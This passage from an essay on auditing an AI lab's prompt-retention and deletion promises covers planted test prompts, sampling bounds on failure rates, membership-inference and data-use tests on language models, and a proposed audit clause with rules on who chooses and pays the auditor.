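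The auditor should trace flagged items in both directions. Starting from a flag, it checks that Larkfield recorded it, reviewed it and deleted the prompt on time. Starting from a prompt older than 37 days, it looks for the exception that justifies keeping it. The auditor should also send harmless test prompts, designed to trigger a flag, through every route into the model, including the one contractors use. Such tests could have revealed Anthropic's missing classifier flags long before eleven months had passed. To check the exception for child sexual abuse material, the auditor has to rely on Larkfield's records of past reports, because planting such images would be a crime.

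To test deletion, the auditor plants records and searches for them later. Suppose several customers send a total of 200 ordinary prompts on the auditor's behalf, each containing a phrase that appears nowhere else, and 50 of the prompts go through ZDR accounts. The auditor should find the other 150 in Larkfield's safety log on day 20, and only those covered by an exception on day 38. The first search checks that the search tool works, since a faulty one would find nothing on either date. The auditor also searches by request ID, since a summary might omit the phrase, and tries to restore an old backup, which should be unreadable by then.

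A test like this could have caught a false promise by Facebook. According to the FTC's proposed Meta order, the company announced in April 2018 that app developers would stop receiving new data about users who had not opened their app for 90 days. The sharing continued for some users until June 2020. A tester could have stopped using an app for 91 days and then asked its developer to request the data. Because the fault affected only some users, the tester would have needed many accounts.

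Checking the inputs to training requires planted records too. An auditor who arrives in December can't compare March's prompts with Larkfield's training data, because Larkfield should have deleted those prompts by May. But the auditor has kept copies of the planted prompts and can search for them in the files Larkfield used for each training run. It should also inspect every job that read the safety log and trace the job's output. Some planted prompts should describe an invented product with an unusual combination of features, because that combination might survive a rewrite that removed the original wording.

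Finally, the auditor publishes each claim, how it tested the claim, the sample size, the failures and any system it could not examine. Gray cites a 2016 consumer finance order against the payment company Dwolla, which had to send the regulator a plan for correcting the problems its audit found. In the order, the regulator assumed that a thorough audit would find problems at any company. Customers should therefore be wary of a report that lists none.

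### How much a clean sample shows

Software can compare the age of every stored record with its deadline, so the auditor doesn't need to sample dates. But a person has to read a reviewer's notes to judge whether they describe real signs of misuse. Nobody can read millions of notes, so the auditor has to sample them.

Suppose a share p of the records breaks the rules and the auditor checks n of them at random. The chance that every check is clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditor wants the largest p that would still produce a clean result 5 per cent of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives:

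p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate. For large samples it is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3.

| Random checks, all clean | Upper bound on failure rate | Possible failures among 10 million records |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 |

If Larkfield holds 10 million records under its exceptions and the auditor checks 300 of them and finds no failures, Larkfield could still have kept about 100,000 records, or 1 per cent, too long. If the auditor finds one failure in the 300, that upper bound rises to about 1.6 per cent. At ten minutes a record, checking 300 records takes 50 hours, while checking 300,000 would take 50,000 hours.

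Failures also tend to cluster. If a neglected system holds 1 per cent of the records, only about three of the 300 checks will fall there. The auditor can instead check 300 records from each system, which makes 3,000 checks for ten systems but gives a useful bound on each system's failure rate.

The formula assumes that the auditor draws from a complete list and that nobody has tampered with the records. Suppose Larkfield secretly kept 500 of a competitor's prompts among the 10 million records. Even if they were on the list, a random sample of 300 would have only about a 1.5 per cent chance of including one. If Larkfield kept them on a server missing from the list, the chance would be zero however many records the auditor checked.

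To find deliberate concealment, the auditor needs information the lab doesn't control. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) analyses a related problem, in which a platform manipulates its model's answers to pass a fairness audit. The auditor catches the platform only if the manipulated answers conflict with what the auditor already knows. At a lab, that knowledge could come from customers' own copies of their requests, the cloud company's bills or an employee's report. Planted prompts also help if the lab can't recognise them, so real customers should send them.

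### Testing whether a lab trained a model on the data

If a lab hides its training files, the auditor can still test the model using membership inference, which uses a model's behaviour to judge whether it was trained on a particular text. Models usually predict text from their training data a little more confidently than similar new text. But they also predict clichés confidently, so the auditor has to estimate how confidently the model would predict the text if it hadn't been trained on it.

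*A Simple Presentation of Robust Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) traces membership inference on large neural networks to Shokri and colleagues, who in 2017 trained imitations of the target model on known data and used them to teach a classifier how models respond to training examples. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) explains why this is difficult for language models. Researchers can't easily assemble matching data for the imitations, and a single text has little effect on a model trained on so many. New text may also overlap with training text, and a paraphrase of training text may no longer match the original. The paper proposes a score that corrects for the model's uncertainty about the next word, which reduces noise under some conditions. A prompt that the lab rewrote before training would still be hard to find.

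A test can also appear to work for the wrong reason. If the suspected prompts date from 2026 and the comparison texts from 2024, the test may detect the difference in dates instead of whether the model was trained on the prompts. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) is a benchmark for comparing such tests on language models, designed to control for confounding factors.

Planting text gives the auditor a better comparison. Help Net Security's *New observational auditing framework takes aim at machine learning privacy leaks* describes "canaries", artificial records that testers insert into training data to check whether a model memorises them. For example, an auditor could put a random nine-digit code into a prompt and later compare the model's confidence in that code with its confidence in 999 other random codes. If the lab did not train on the prompt, the planted code has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first.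 However, a lab's data filters might remove such an unusual string before training. The article's newer method doesn't require planting, but it tests for leaks of labels, such as a user's recorded choice. It would not show whether a lab trained on a prompt's text.

*A General Framework for Data-Use Auditing of ML Models* (Huang, Gong and Reiter, 2024) introduces a test that uses natural-looking text and limits the risk of a false accusation. To apply it to Larkfield, the auditor would write two versions of each of 1,000 prompts. For each prompt, the auditor would pick one version at random for a customer to send to Larkfield and keep the other secret. Later, the auditor would count the pairs in which the sent version is more familiar to the model. If Larkfield did not train on the prompts, the sent version should be more familiar in about half the pairs, because the auditor chose it at random.

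Huang and colleagues let the auditor check pairs in random order and stop early. After each check, a statistical procedure estimates a range for the number of wins among all N pairs. The auditor concludes that the lab used the data once the bottom of the range reaches a threshold T. This could be a false accusation for two reasons. The range might be wrong, which has a probability of at most α, or the sent versions might win at least T times by luck. The total risk stays below p if:

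(e^(r − 1) / r^r)^(N/2) ≤ p − α, where r = 2T/N

For 1,000 pairs, with p at 5 per cent and α at 2.5 per cent, the lowest threshold that meets this condition is 562 wins.

Huang and colleagues tested this on Llama 2, a language model from Meta. They marked 1,000 of 10,000 sentences and fine-tuned the model on the whole set. The test detected the data after a single pass in all 20 experiments, and detected nothing before fine-tuning. They did not try it on pre-training, which would have required enormous computing power.

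Huang and colleagues' marked sentences made up a tenth of the fine-tuning data, but a customer's share of a lab's training data would be far smaller. *Anonymity Unveiled* (Chen and Pattabiraman, 2025) stress-tested the method and found that it still succeeded every time when 1 per cent of the data was marked. At 0.1 per cent, it succeeded 20 per cent of the time, or 5 per cent if the model returned only labels. The paper's rival tool, designed for people with little data to mark, does better with so little marked data but does not yet work on large general-purpose models. If Larkfield mixed the auditor's 1,000 prompts into 10 million training examples, the marked share would be only 0.01 per cent.

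A negative result is therefore weak evidence. If training raised the chance of the sent version winning from 50 to 51 per cent, the auditor would expect 510 wins in 1,000 pairs, far below the threshold of 562. Even a simpler test that counted every pair would need about 21,000 pairs to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting this effect.

A lab could also try to defeat the test. Huang and colleagues found that adding noise during training could cut detections from 20 in 20 to one or two in some settings, but it lowered an image classifier's accuracy from 74 to 64 per cent. Rewriting the prompts might reduce accuracy less. The lab could also give the auditor a different model, which *XAudit* (2022) treats as undetectable from the answers alone. The paper suggests that a trusted third party could hold the model and answer the auditor's questions. The third party would also have to confirm that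 the lab's customers get the same model.

A positive result is much stronger evidence, but the auditor must still find out how the text reached the model. An employee might have clicked "thumbs down" on the answer, which would have permitted training on it. An auditor who tests many models should also set p well below 5 per cent, because at 5 per cent the test could wrongly implicate one lab in twenty.

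### Who should choose and pay the auditor

An auditor that depends on the lab for next year's contract has a reason to avoid damaging findings. Gray notes that in 2011 the US regulator of financial auditors reported serious problems in more than a third of the PwC audits it had inspected, including too much reliance on managers' statements. Those were financial audits, but PwC also assessed Google's and Facebook's privacy programmes.

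Gray suggests that the FTC hire and direct the assessors while the company pays. She cites the agency's order against Herbalife, a direct-selling company, under which the FTC could object to the auditor's work plan and budget and dismiss the auditor. Larkfield is not under an FTC order, so its customers need to take on the FTC's role.

Customers have a strong interest in prompt deletion, but less interest in whether Larkfield keeps enough evidence to investigate an attack on someone else. The group that chooses the auditor should therefore also include people who care about the minimum retention period.

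Larkfield's contract already lets each customer appoint an auditor. If even 100 of its 10,000 customers did so, 100 firms would ask to inspect the same log. A shared audit would give most of those customers less reason to appoint their own auditor. Gray reports that an FTC official expected one privacy audit to cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and possibly take six months. At $500,000, a shared audit would cost Larkfield $50 per customer.

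### What the auditor may read

Every auditor is one more person who could leak a customer's secrets, but most of the audit does not require reading customers' prompts. The auditor can test deletion and find unlogged access using only dates, ID numbers and access records, and it already knows what its planted prompts contain.

It is harder for the auditor to judge whether a reviewer had good reason to keep a prompt without reading it. The auditor could ask customers for permission, but would then sample only from those who agreed, and would not find out if Larkfield treated the others' data worse. Customers could instead agree in their contracts to let the auditor read a small random sample of prompts. If the auditor read 300 prompts out of 10 million, each prompt would have about a 1 in 33,000 chance of being selected. A law firm with privileged documents might still refuse, and the auditor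 should publish the share of the log that such refusals exclude.

Cryptography may eventually reduce auditors' need for access. Bellet (2025) describes a system that lets a developer prove, without revealing the data or the model, that it ran a privacy-protecting training method correctly. The system is practical for models with up to about 10,000 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while large language models have billions.

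Larkfield's existing clauses also need an amendment to allow audits. Their closed list of uses doesn't include audits, so an auditor who opened the safety log would break the promise.

> **Audit.** Every year, an independent auditor will test this commitment on Larkfield's live systems. This is a permitted use of the safety log. A panel will choose the auditor and approve its plan. The panel will consist of four representatives elected by customers, two safety researchers and one privacy specialist, none of them paid by Larkfield. Larkfield will pay three years' fees in advance into an account that the panel controls. Only the panel may dismiss the auditor. The auditor may not sell Larkfield other services. It may search any system, plant records without warning and interview staff without their managers. It may read up to 300 randomly chosen prompts a year, and others if it has specific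 evidence of a breach, but only on Larkfield's premises and under the same access logging as Larkfield's staff. A customer may exclude its prompts from the random sample. The auditor will keep its working papers for five years, outside the deletion deadline, and will identify logged requests in them only by ID number. Within 60 days of finishing, it will publish every test, sample size and failure, and every system or share of the log it could not examine. It may leave out only customers' identities and details that would help attackers, and will mark each omission. Within 30 days of the report, Larkfield will publish a dated plan to correct each failure.

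The auditor can read at most 300 prompts, so even if all of them are in order, it can only show that unjustified retention is below about 1 per cent. A larger sample would give a tighter bound but expose more customers' text. The clause also doesn't fully cover customers who hold their own logs. The auditor can test Larkfield's software and the signals it sends, but needs each customer's permission to compare those signals with the stored prompts.
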